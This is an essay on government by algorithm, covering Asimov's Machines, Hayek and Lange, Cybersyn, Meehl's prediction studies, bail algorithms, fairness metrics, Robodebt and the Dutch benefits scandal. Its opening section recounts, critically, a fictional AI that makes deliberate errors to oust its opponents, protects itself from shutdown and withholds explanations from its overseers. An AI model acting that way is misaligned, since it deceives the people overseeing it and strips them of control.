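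The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, has noticed some small errors. The steel industry has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine has fallen short. The engineers tell him that the Machines cannot make mistakes and that no human could check them anyway, since each comes from ten generations of computers that designed their successors. Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful businessmen who hate taking instructions from a computer, is ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

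Calvin tells him that disobedience cannot work, because the Machine records each time an executive departs from an instruction and allows for it the next time. If a manager always makes a tenth more steel than he is asked for, a Machine that wants 110 tons will ask for 100. She believes the errors are deliberate. Each one has removed a member of the Society from his position, or soon will, while doing him as little harm as possible. The owner of an iodine plant went out of business because his Machine never warned him about a more efficient competitor, and he now works as an engineer in the competitor's plant. The Machines reason that their destruction would harm humanity, so they protect themselves by moving their opponents to jobs where they can do no damage.

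According to Calvin, the Machines pursue the good of humanity as a whole, though people think they balance supply and demand. Only the Machines know what that good is. It might be a world of cities, a return to farming, or a society of rigid castes. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine to account for the steel error, it answers that "the matter admits of no explanation". Calvin thinks the truth would hurt people's pride, and the Machines may not hurt people. Humans have therefore lost the choice of aims without knowing it, and they have no way to find out.

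Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. Her best argument is that humanity never had any say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war. But people could study those forces and do something about them, for instance by storing grain against a bad harvest. The Machines anticipate and respond to whatever people try, which the weather does not, so they leave less room for resistance.

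Calvin's evidence is also weak. She assumes that the Machines are right and reads every apparent error as part of their plan, so nothing they do could show that she is mistaken. A Machine with a hidden fault would also produce small errors and no explanation, so the characters cannot know that their ruler is flawless, even in a story that gives such a ruler every advantage. When Byerley asks how they can risk her being wrong, she says that they must, which is true only because nobody can now switch the Machines off.

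### The planning dispute

In the same story, a regional official mentions a job the Machines cannot do. Experienced cotton buyers pull a tuft from a bale, feel it, tease it apart, perhaps touch it with their tongues, and assign the bale to one of about a dozen classes. Neither the buyers nor the chemists can say exactly what they are testing, so nobody has any data to give the Machine.

Economists had been arguing over a wider form of this difficulty since the 1920s. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the relevant information about resources, techniques and what people want, because this information exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the heads of many people. He granted that if one mind did have it all, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic.

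Hayek meant knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", as distinct from scientific knowledge, which a committee of experts might well have. A factory manager, for example, knows that one machine stands idle on Thursdays, and a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Such facts change from day to day, and official statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in location and quality. He concluded that the person on the spot must make the decisions that depend on these facts.

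That person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argued that prices supply that information. Suppose a tin mine closes somewhere, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to.

Earlier economists had shown that a set of equations could describe the right prices for a socialist economy, but critics, including Hayek, replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that planners instead find the prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In an essay published in 1967 he asked, "so what's the trouble?" and wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than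 a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device whose trial and error causes booms, slumps and undeserved losses.

A small example shows how much of the problem this solves. Suppose that at a price *p* manufacturers want 100 − 2*p* tons of tin and mines supply 10 + *p* tons. Supply equals demand at a price of 30, when both are 40 tons. Trial and error would reach that price in stages. At a price of 20, for instance, manufacturers want 60 tons and mines supply only 30, so the price must rise. A computer can calculate the right price at once. Now suppose a mine floods and supply falls to 4 + *p*. The right price becomes 32 and the quantity 36 tons, but the computer will keep producing 30 until someone enters the new supply figures. Someone must also provide the 100 and the 2, which summarise the circumstances of every firm that uses tin.

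Lange's essay deals with the computing problem of how to solve the equations, rather than the knowledge problem of how to get the right numbers into them. Hayek had already called the computing problem a matter of logic in 1945. Lange admitted that some processes might be too complex for any computer, and he wanted to keep the market for consumer goods and check computed forecasts against it. He thought computers would be most useful for long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide. But the planner must first choose what the computer should maximise, such as the growth of national income, because the equations can't determine that goal.

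Machine learning, the training of models on data, changes part of the knowledge problem. A program can learn to grade cotton from thousands of measured samples labelled with buyers' verdicts, so nobody has to explain how to do it. The complaint about statistics is also weaker now that a computer can take in individual sales, deliveries and sensor readings as they happen, instead of yearly totals.

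Other parts of the problem remain. Some knowledge does not exist until somebody has to act on it. A manager, for example, may discover how to do without tin only when its price doubles. People also have reasons to misreport what they know. A factory manager who expects a higher target for reporting spare capacity will probably not report it. Finally, a program trained on market prices has learned from the system that a central plan would replace.

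The argument also applies unevenly to government. Public decisions often have no market price to guide them, so a city choosing a road-builder has to plan anyway. It can count traffic centrally, but the people who know which corner floods every November live beside it, and the city will learn about the flooding only if somebody asks them or gives them a reason to speak.

### Project Cybersyn in Chile

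Chile's government tried to manage part of a national economy with one computer between 1971 and 1973. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected in 1970, had nationalised the major mining companies and 68 other firms by the end of his first full year. The state could hardly keep track of them. It had divided the management posts among the governing parties, and some of the appointees were incompetent or corrupt. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to ask for help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management.

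The historian Eden Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, describes how the system was meant to work. Engineers visited each factory, drew a flow chart of its production and chose about five figures to watch, such as raw materials used or energy needed. One figure, the share of workers absent that day, served as a measure of "social unease". Every day the factories would send their figures by telex, a network for typed messages, to a single mainframe computer in Santiago.

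A program called Cyberstride then discarded the figures that fell within their normal range and checked the rest for signs of a trend, so that officials could act before a shortage occurred. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that the program used statistical forecasting to estimate whether an unusual figure was a temporary fluctuation or the start of a lasting change.

When a figure fell outside its range, the program produced an alert, which was to go first to the factory's manager. He had a fixed time to solve the problem in any way he liked. If he failed, the alert would move up to the committee for that industry, then to the management of the development agency, and finally to its most senior officials. Beer called the choice of these time limits "designing freedom", since a longer limit gave a factory more independence. The procedure partly answered Hayek's objection, because it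 left ordinary decisions to the people on the spot and sent upward only what they could not handle.

Beer's team designed a control room for the hardest cases. It had seven chairs in an inward-facing circle, with screens around them, and large buttons instead of keyboards so that people who could not type could operate the room. A separate program was to simulate the whole economy and let officials test a policy before adopting it. The computer never issued orders to a factory, but because it controlled which facts reached which people, the design was an algocracy in Danaher's sense.

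The system's one great success came in October 1972, when a strike by 40,000 truck drivers threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre around the telex machines, which carried about 2,000 messages a day. Officials used them to find out which roads were open and to send fuel, materials and about 200 loyal trucks where they were most needed. The government survived, though Allende had to take three senior officers into his cabinet. Afterwards officials produced a daily report on the economy from figures a few days old, instead of waiting six months for them. Medina's evidence for the network's importance comes largely from people who worked for the government, but the speed of the messages is not in doubt. Both during the strike and afterwards, officials used the network to coordinate people and did not need a machine to make judgements.

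Much of the rest of the plan was never carried out. By May 1973 the system covered about 27% of the nationalised firms. The simulator never got beyond experiments, and the control room, finished in December 1972, never went into regular use. Simple versions of the room, with blackboards for screens, were supposed to let workers in each factory share in decisions, but nobody built them. Engineers were told to design the factory models with the workers but often talked to management instead, and most workers never heard of the project. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office also broke the rule about alerts by sending each day's results to the development agency without notifying the factory managers first.

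This matters for any promise that a system will protect local independence, because the rule depended on an office in Santiago holding back information it already had, and the office did not do so. Beer warned that his tools "could become instruments of oppression" if people took over some of them without the rest of the design. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems, much as Wiener had predicted.

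Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the strike. Flores concluded that the system could do little about inflation, hoarding, lost foreign credit or the threat of a coup. Beer wanted to extend it, and planned to put meters in a sample of homes so that people could signal their pleasure or displeasure at televised speeches. The army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, before Cybersyn was finished, so no one learned whether the completed system would have managed the factories well. The short trial does support Flores on one point, since the government learned little from production figures about the crises that were destroying it.

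### Weizenbaum's refusal

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to starting, as Beer and Lange had, from what computers could do for a government. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs would soon treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that there are things computers ought not to do, even if they can.

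Weizenbaum's targets included the artificial-intelligence researcher John McCarthy, who had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it was obscene even to ask this. He argued that people learn what loss, shame and trust are by living in a human body among other people, and that a computer's intelligence, however great, would always be alien to these concerns. He separated deciding, which can be a matter of calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. He believed that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise. He also worried about large programs that many people had patched over the years, until no one understood them or felt responsible for what they did.

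This combines two reasons that should be separated. If computers should not judge because they do not understand what a prison sentence does to a person, the objection is about ability. It would weaken if a computer came to show such understanding, or if its sentences proved consistently fairer than those of judges who supposedly have it. This reason therefore does not fully support Weizenbaum's "whether or not".

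The other reason is about what people owe one another. A defendant may be entitled to a judge who could also be put on trial, who has to look at the person being sentenced, and who must answer for the sentence afterwards. Better results cannot refute that claim, just as they could not refute Kant's complaint about a kind ruler. This is the stronger of the two reasons, and it explains why Weizenbaum chose judges and therapists as his examples rather than engineers.

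However, Weizenbaum's argument leaves unclear which decisions need a human being. Hardly anybody needs one to calculate a bus timetable, and a rejected bidder for a road contract probably wants a correct decision more than a sympathetic one. Decisions about welfare payments or parole lie somewhere between the bidder's case and the defendant's, and many of the officials who make them never meet the person concerned. And if a formula would wrongly keep fewer people in prison than a parole board does, some prisoners lose months or years of their lives so that a human being can make the decision, and Weizenbaum's argument has to be good enough to justify that to them.

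## Formulas compared with officials, 1954 to today

Weizenbaum's refusal deprives prisoners of freedom only if formulas judge them better than parole boards do. Researchers began testing this in the 1920s with pencils and adding machines, and have since compared formulas with psychiatrists, doctors and judges. These comparisons are the best evidence that machines decide better than officials, though they cover only one kind of decision.

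### Meehl's comparison

The sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would commit new crimes after their release. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Burgess chose 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

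In 1928 Burgess compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they expected him to break it, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. Burgess's rule, with a pass mark of ten points, was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole and 51% when it predicted that he would break it, so neither psychiatrist beat it on either kind of prediction. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule had to make a prediction for everyone.

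Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about twenty studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Clinical prediction meant whatever a specialist does in his head, and statistical prediction meant applying a fixed rule based on how often things had happened in the past. He compared them only on questions that had a few possible answers and where both methods used the same information. The specialists never predicted better than the formulas. In one study of shock therapy, the formula used the psychiatrists' rather vague impressions of their patients and still predicted the results much better than the psychiatrists did. People seem to be good at noticing things about a case but bad at combining them into a judgment.

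Later reviews mostly agree with Meehl. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and specialists in 6% to 16%. In *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the specialists' share at no more than 5%, slightly below this range. A 2006 review of 48 predictions, which Recht also reports, favoured formulas in 52% of cases and specialists in 10%, with little difference in the rest. Formulas are therefore usually modestly more accurate than specialists or about equally accurate, and even equal accuracy matters to a government because a formula costs far less than a psychiatrist.

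### Why formulas win on average

Recht argues that the way researchers keep score almost guarantees this result. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster gives each man a probability *p* of reoffending. The penalty is the square of the gap between *p* and what happens, counting 1 for a new crime and 0 for none. Statisticians call this the Brier score, and a lower score is better. If everyone gets the same *p*, the average penalty is

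0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the rate at which such men reoffend. If an official trusts his impressions and gives half the men a 0.1 chance of reoffending and the other half 0.5, but both halves reoffend at the same rate, his average penalty is 0.25. He does worse than the table of past rates because he predicts different risks for two groups whose risk is the same.

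Recht proves more generally that, among people with the same data, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs and how mistakes are scored. When predictions are scored by averages, a rule based on past averages is very hard to beat.

The proof assumes that the official knows nothing more than the formula does. Meehl's own exception is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table. But Meehl wanted to count how often specialists are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception, and to ignore them if they still do worse than the table. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed studies in which specialists had extra information, such as interviews, and found no evidence that it made them more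 accurate than formulas.

The proof also assumes that the future resembles the past. Recht points out that populations change faster than most institutions update their formulas, and that some medical risk scores become ineffective within years but stay in use for decades. And a formula applies its mistakes to everybody, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe.

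Recht exaggerates when he calls the contest "a rigged game". If a parole board makes ten more mistakes per hundred cases than a formula would, ten more people are wrongly in prison or wrongly free, so the average matters to them. He is more convincing when he says that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. A judge may release a mother partly for her children's sake, but the judge gets no credit for that in a contest that counts only new crimes.

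### The bail study

The most influential modern comparison is about bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, supposedly based on what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the age, current charge and criminal history of some of the defendants, then tested it on cases left out of the training. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the model mainly predicted missed court dates, which the study's headline figures count as "crime".

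Comparing a model with judges in this way is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a young man with a clean record because he threatened a witness in the courtroom. The model's data include his age and record but not the threat. It was trained on similar men whom judges released, most of whom behaved well, so it rates him as safe. Researchers who rely on that rating will count the judge's good decision as a mistake.

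Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem because New York assigned cases to judges more or less by chance. Some judges therefore released many more people than others even though their cases were similar on average. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since they knew how all of them had behaved. They then used the model to pick the riskiest of these for jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Any difference in missed court dates came from the choice of which additional people to jail, and the model's choices would have led to fewer missed dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

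This comparison works only for jailing more people. To estimate what would happen if the model could also release people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume how those people would have behaved, based on similar defendants who went free. They then tested how much the results depended on that assumption. In one such simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A city could choose either result or some of each, and the model can estimate the trade-off between them but not which the city should prefer.

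Judges may also have had aims that the main prediction didn't cover, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities. The researchers checked and found that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole gap to the judges' other aims. But the simulation replaces the judges completely, which almost no court has done.

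### Judges who receive a score

The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* describes four ways to make such decisions: officials decide without an algorithm, officials see only an algorithm's prediction, officials see a prediction and a recommendation, or a rule determines the outcome without them. Most public argument is about the first and the last, although courts usually use something in between.

Kentucky provided an early test when it made risk scores a required part of bail decisions in 2011. The legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly. Within a few years the judges had largely returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests rose a little instead of falling. The Kentucky score was cruder than the New York model, so this is not a direct test of the simulation, but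 it does show that much of a predicted gain can be lost when a person has to act on the score.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found something similar in sentences for serious crimes in Virginia. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient to young defendants, who tend to have high scores. Many people believe that the young deserve leniency because they are less to blame for what they do. If the judges believed this too, they were pursuing an aim that the score did not include, and their leniency would look like bad prediction in a study that counts only reoffending. Part of the gap in New York may have the same explanation.

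Officials also make plain errors when they overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in effect carried out Meehl's broken-leg test by measuring how bail judges did when they departed from a recommendation. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that nobody looked worse merely for being lenient. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts it did not have. A court that banned overrides would therefore gain accuracy overall but lose the better decisions of that 10%, so it might do better to identify those judges.

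A recommendation can also change judges' decisions without giving them new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines Kentucky, where judges already received risk predictions before June 2011. From that month, they also received a recommendation not to require money for release when the defendant's risk was low or moderate. The predictions stayed the same, but in cases near the cut-off, the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely not to require money. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 50%, and Albright was still revising the paper for a journal in December 2025.

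Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. A judge who had followed the official advice could share the blame with the legislature that issued it, while one who had ignored it would face the blame alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* supports this explanation. Judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before standing for re-election, and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in how defendants behaved. These judges seem to have followed the algorithm when it suited them, rather than out of automation bias, the usual worry about a human in the loop. Judges elsewhere paid such advice little attention. In Harris County, Texas, according to *Judging Risk*, a federal court found that judges had departed from recommendations to release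 people as much as 66% of the time.

Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendations than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. Using a score can therefore widen the gap between two people even when both receive the same score.

All these tools are formulas that use a limited number of facts. Language models can read the whole file, but research comparing them with officials is newer and mostly doesn't check decisions against later events. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy,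 while the judges did the reverse. Newer models may behave differently, but the larger difficulty is that no later event, such as a missed court date, shows who was right. Whether someone prefers GPT-4o's decisions or the judges' will depend on how strictly they want judges to apply the law.

### Two standards of fairness

Even when everyone agrees on what a formula should predict, and it predicts accurately, people must still choose how to measure its fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. It found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. This was broadly correct, but so was the company's reply that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

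The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why they can hardly avoid conflicting. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the tool had labelled low-risk.
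- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high-risk.

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3). Half the people in Group A will reoffend, as will a fifth of those in Group B.

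| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will reoffend and have a high-risk label | 350 | 140 |
| Will not reoffend but have a high-risk label | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 60/800 = 0.075 |

In both groups, 70% of the people given the label will reoffend. But among people who won't reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be given the label as those in Group B.

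The tool's makers can remove this gap only by creating another. If they keep the false negative rate at 0.3 and reduce Group A's false positive rate to 0.075, about 90% of the people labelled high-risk in Group A will reoffend, compared with 70% in Group B. Judges would then have to interpret the same label differently for each group. If they keep the positive predictive value at 0.7 instead, the tool must miss 82.5% of those in Group A who will reoffend, but only 30% in Group B. Better data would narrow the conflict, but it disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never labels someone high-risk who will not reoffend. The base rates are also doubtful, because courts record arrests, and police do not watch every neighbourhood equally closely.

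Requiring the label to mean the same thing for every group protects judges and the public from relying on a score that is less reliable for some defendants than for others. Requiring equal false positive rates protects harmless people in the group with more reoffenders, who would otherwise be wrongly labelled more often because of what others in the group do. Data cannot settle which protection matters more. Their importance also depends on what follows from the label. If a high score leads to a reminder about the court date, a false positive does very little harm, but if it leads to jail, the person may lose a job.

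Somebody has to choose how the state distributes its mistakes among citizens, and whoever builds the tool will do so by default. A software company has no authority to make that choice. An individual judge is badly placed to make it, because the standards concern rates across thousands of defendants and a judge sees one at a time. The choice belongs with a legislature, or with a public body that answers to one, which can announce the standard and face objections to it. This is practicable because, as Albright explains, a prediction is separate from a recommendation, and many recommendations fit the same prediction. In Kentucky, the legislature was responsible for the advice judges received, and voters could at least blame it for that advice.

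### From bail to budgets

Meehl's result applies where a question has a few possible answers, a machine can read the data, there are many similar cases, and people agree on what counts as a mistake. Governments face many such questions, including which restaurants to inspect first, how many children will start school, and which contractors are likely to finish late. On these questions, officials who prefer their own judgment to a well-tested formula should have to show that they do better, and the evidence from bail decisions suggests that most could not.

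Laws and budgets depend on many such predictions, but also on a judgment about what counts as a good result. Everyone can see whether a defendant came back to court. But a budget that moves money from roads to hospitals will make some people healthier and give others longer commutes, and legislators disagree about it even when they accept every forecast. Philosophers who argue that machines would govern more competently therefore need more than Meehl's studies, which compared formulas and specialists only after someone had set the aim.

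Testing is also much harder. Kleinberg and colleagues could estimate what would have happened under other decisions because similar cases had been assigned to different judges by chance. A country passes one budget a year, and no other country with the same economy passes a different one for comparison. Researchers can sometimes compare regions that adopted a law at different times, but they get a few dozen cases instead of hundreds of thousands, and the regions differ in other ways. Large reforms also change the behaviour a model learned from. If a government doubles a tax, records of what people did under the old rate are a poor guide to what they will do under the new one. This is a version of Dubarle's worry about players who see the predictions.

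American administrative law offers one way to delegate decisions that are hard to check. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) discusses how Congress gives power to expert agencies whose work neither it nor the courts can easily judge. Agencies must give their true reasons, consider the evidence and hear from the people affected, so a court can review how they reached a decision even when it cannot tell whether the decision was correct. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI systems that help to regulate AI, and they would suit a bail algorithm too. But Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Such a principle is easy to write for bail, such as jailing as few people as possible while keeping missed court dates below a certain rate. For a national budget, a principle precise enough for a machine to follow would have to specify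 trade-offs such as how much road repair to give up for shorter hospital queues, and agreeing on those trade-offs would already settle most of the budget.

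## Automated benefit decisions that went wrong, 2005 to 2025

Meehl's formulas did well in tests against specialists who had the same facts. Governments have also automated decisions with formulas that nobody had tested, sometimes without facts that officials used to collect, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a computer model played a smaller part, and the law and officials caused most of the harm. Official inquiries in both countries make it possible to distinguish the effects of automation from those of the law and officials' decisions.

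### Robodebt and income averaging

Australians on unemployment, student or parenting benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and by law their benefit depends on that fortnight's income. The tax office gets income figures from employers, but these often cover a whole year. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services used the employers' figures to look for people who had reported too little income.

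Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The department's program divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. It therefore shows A$13,000 of undeclared income where there was none. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight, and an income of A$1,000 would have cancelled it, she appears to owe A$6,500. The department could add a 10% penalty.

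Averaging over the six months she worked would have avoided this, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Few people on benefits earn the same amount all year. According to government data in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, incomes were stable for under 3% of people on youth payments, about 5% on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% on parenting payments.

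For years the department had compared the two sets of figures only to decide which files to review. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference themselves on a website, and if they did not, the program averaged their income and raised a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

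### Proving that a debt did not exist

The new procedure reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online, because the planned savings depended on using fewer staff.

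Many people never answered. In trials in 2015 only about 40% made contact, and some letters went to addresses people had left years before. Others logged on and confirmed the yearly total, as instructed in the letter, without being warned that the program would then spread it over the whole period. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. The notices did not explain how it had calculated the debts.

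In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) of Australia's Federal Court put the whole scheme's unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and cutting current benefits. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024), in *Robodebt*, calculate that the debts affected about 2% of Australian adults.

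### Warnings and evasions

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change.

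By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated the scheme. Officials gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, and when he pressed them for the 2014 advice, they gave a false explanation of why the two disagreed. His April 2017 report found the debts accurate on the available information, and ministers quoted it against their critics for years. About four-fifths of the scheme's roughly 1.15 million reviews came after the start of 2017, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

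Some recipients appealed and won, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled repeatedly that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the decisions to a higher level of the tribunal, and the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018 a law firm sent the department draft advice against averaging, but the department never asked for a final version. The government gave up the practice only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against it and a recipient had taken her case to the Federal Court.

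### Findings and compensation

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty as well as carelessness. In 2021, before her inquiry began, the judge who approved the first class-action settlement had preferred to believe in a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement*, 2021).

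The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) has since confirmed part of the darker account. It examined six people whom Holmes had referred and found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer the officials for prosecution, because a criminal court could not have used their key admissions. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who let the plan go ahead and later became prime minister.

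The government refunded or cancelled the debts from 2020 and paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. In June 2026 Justice Beach replaced that settlement with one worth up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 people had registered for a share. Most can choose either a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or an individual assessment of their losses, which may take until July 2028.

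### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Under laws that took effect in 2005, the Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and works out the amount due later. Parents pay part of the bill and may have to prove that they did. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000 and the parents owe €1,000, but they can prove paying only €800. A proportionate rule would recognise €9,800 of costs and cover 90% of that, or €8,820, so the parents would repay €180. The tax authority instead applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which such parents lost the entire benefit and had to repay €9,000.

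Tax officials and judges shaped this rule. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it for years, then decided in October 2019 that the law allowed a proportionate calculation. Even if a computer calculated the €9,000, a clerk following the rule would have reached the same figure.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority introduced in 2013. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each application a risk score. Officials then examined those with the highest scores. Not being Dutch raised an applicant's score, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The officials were not told what had raised a score, so they could not explain it to the parents or judge whether the suspicion made sense.

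Much of the harm did not depend on the model. After a 2013 scandal over gangs that used Bulgarians to claim Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher checks. Fraud investigators picked out whole childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects. According to the National Ombudsman's 2017 report on one such agency, officials stopped payments to 232 families before establishing that any had done wrong, and often did not tell parents which documents were missing. Officials also searched for applicants by nationality, and refused payment plans to parents they classed as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate families from that childcare agency, but her superiors set the advice aside.

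In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, though Rutte won the election two months later and stayed on as prime minister. Parents whom the state recognises as victims get at least €30,000 and can claim more if they lost more. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000, but thousands were still waiting for a decision on their further losses.

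### One error, repeated

Officials make mistakes too, but an officer who misreads one payslip does not misread the next thousand in the same way. Robodebt repeated its error in every case where someone's income varied and the recorded dates covered too long a period. The old procedure also had an accidental safeguard, because each accusation took up an officer's time and so the department accused only the people it had most reason to suspect. Once an accusation took almost no staff time, the department could pursue people on much weaker evidence and leave them to spend their own time checking it.

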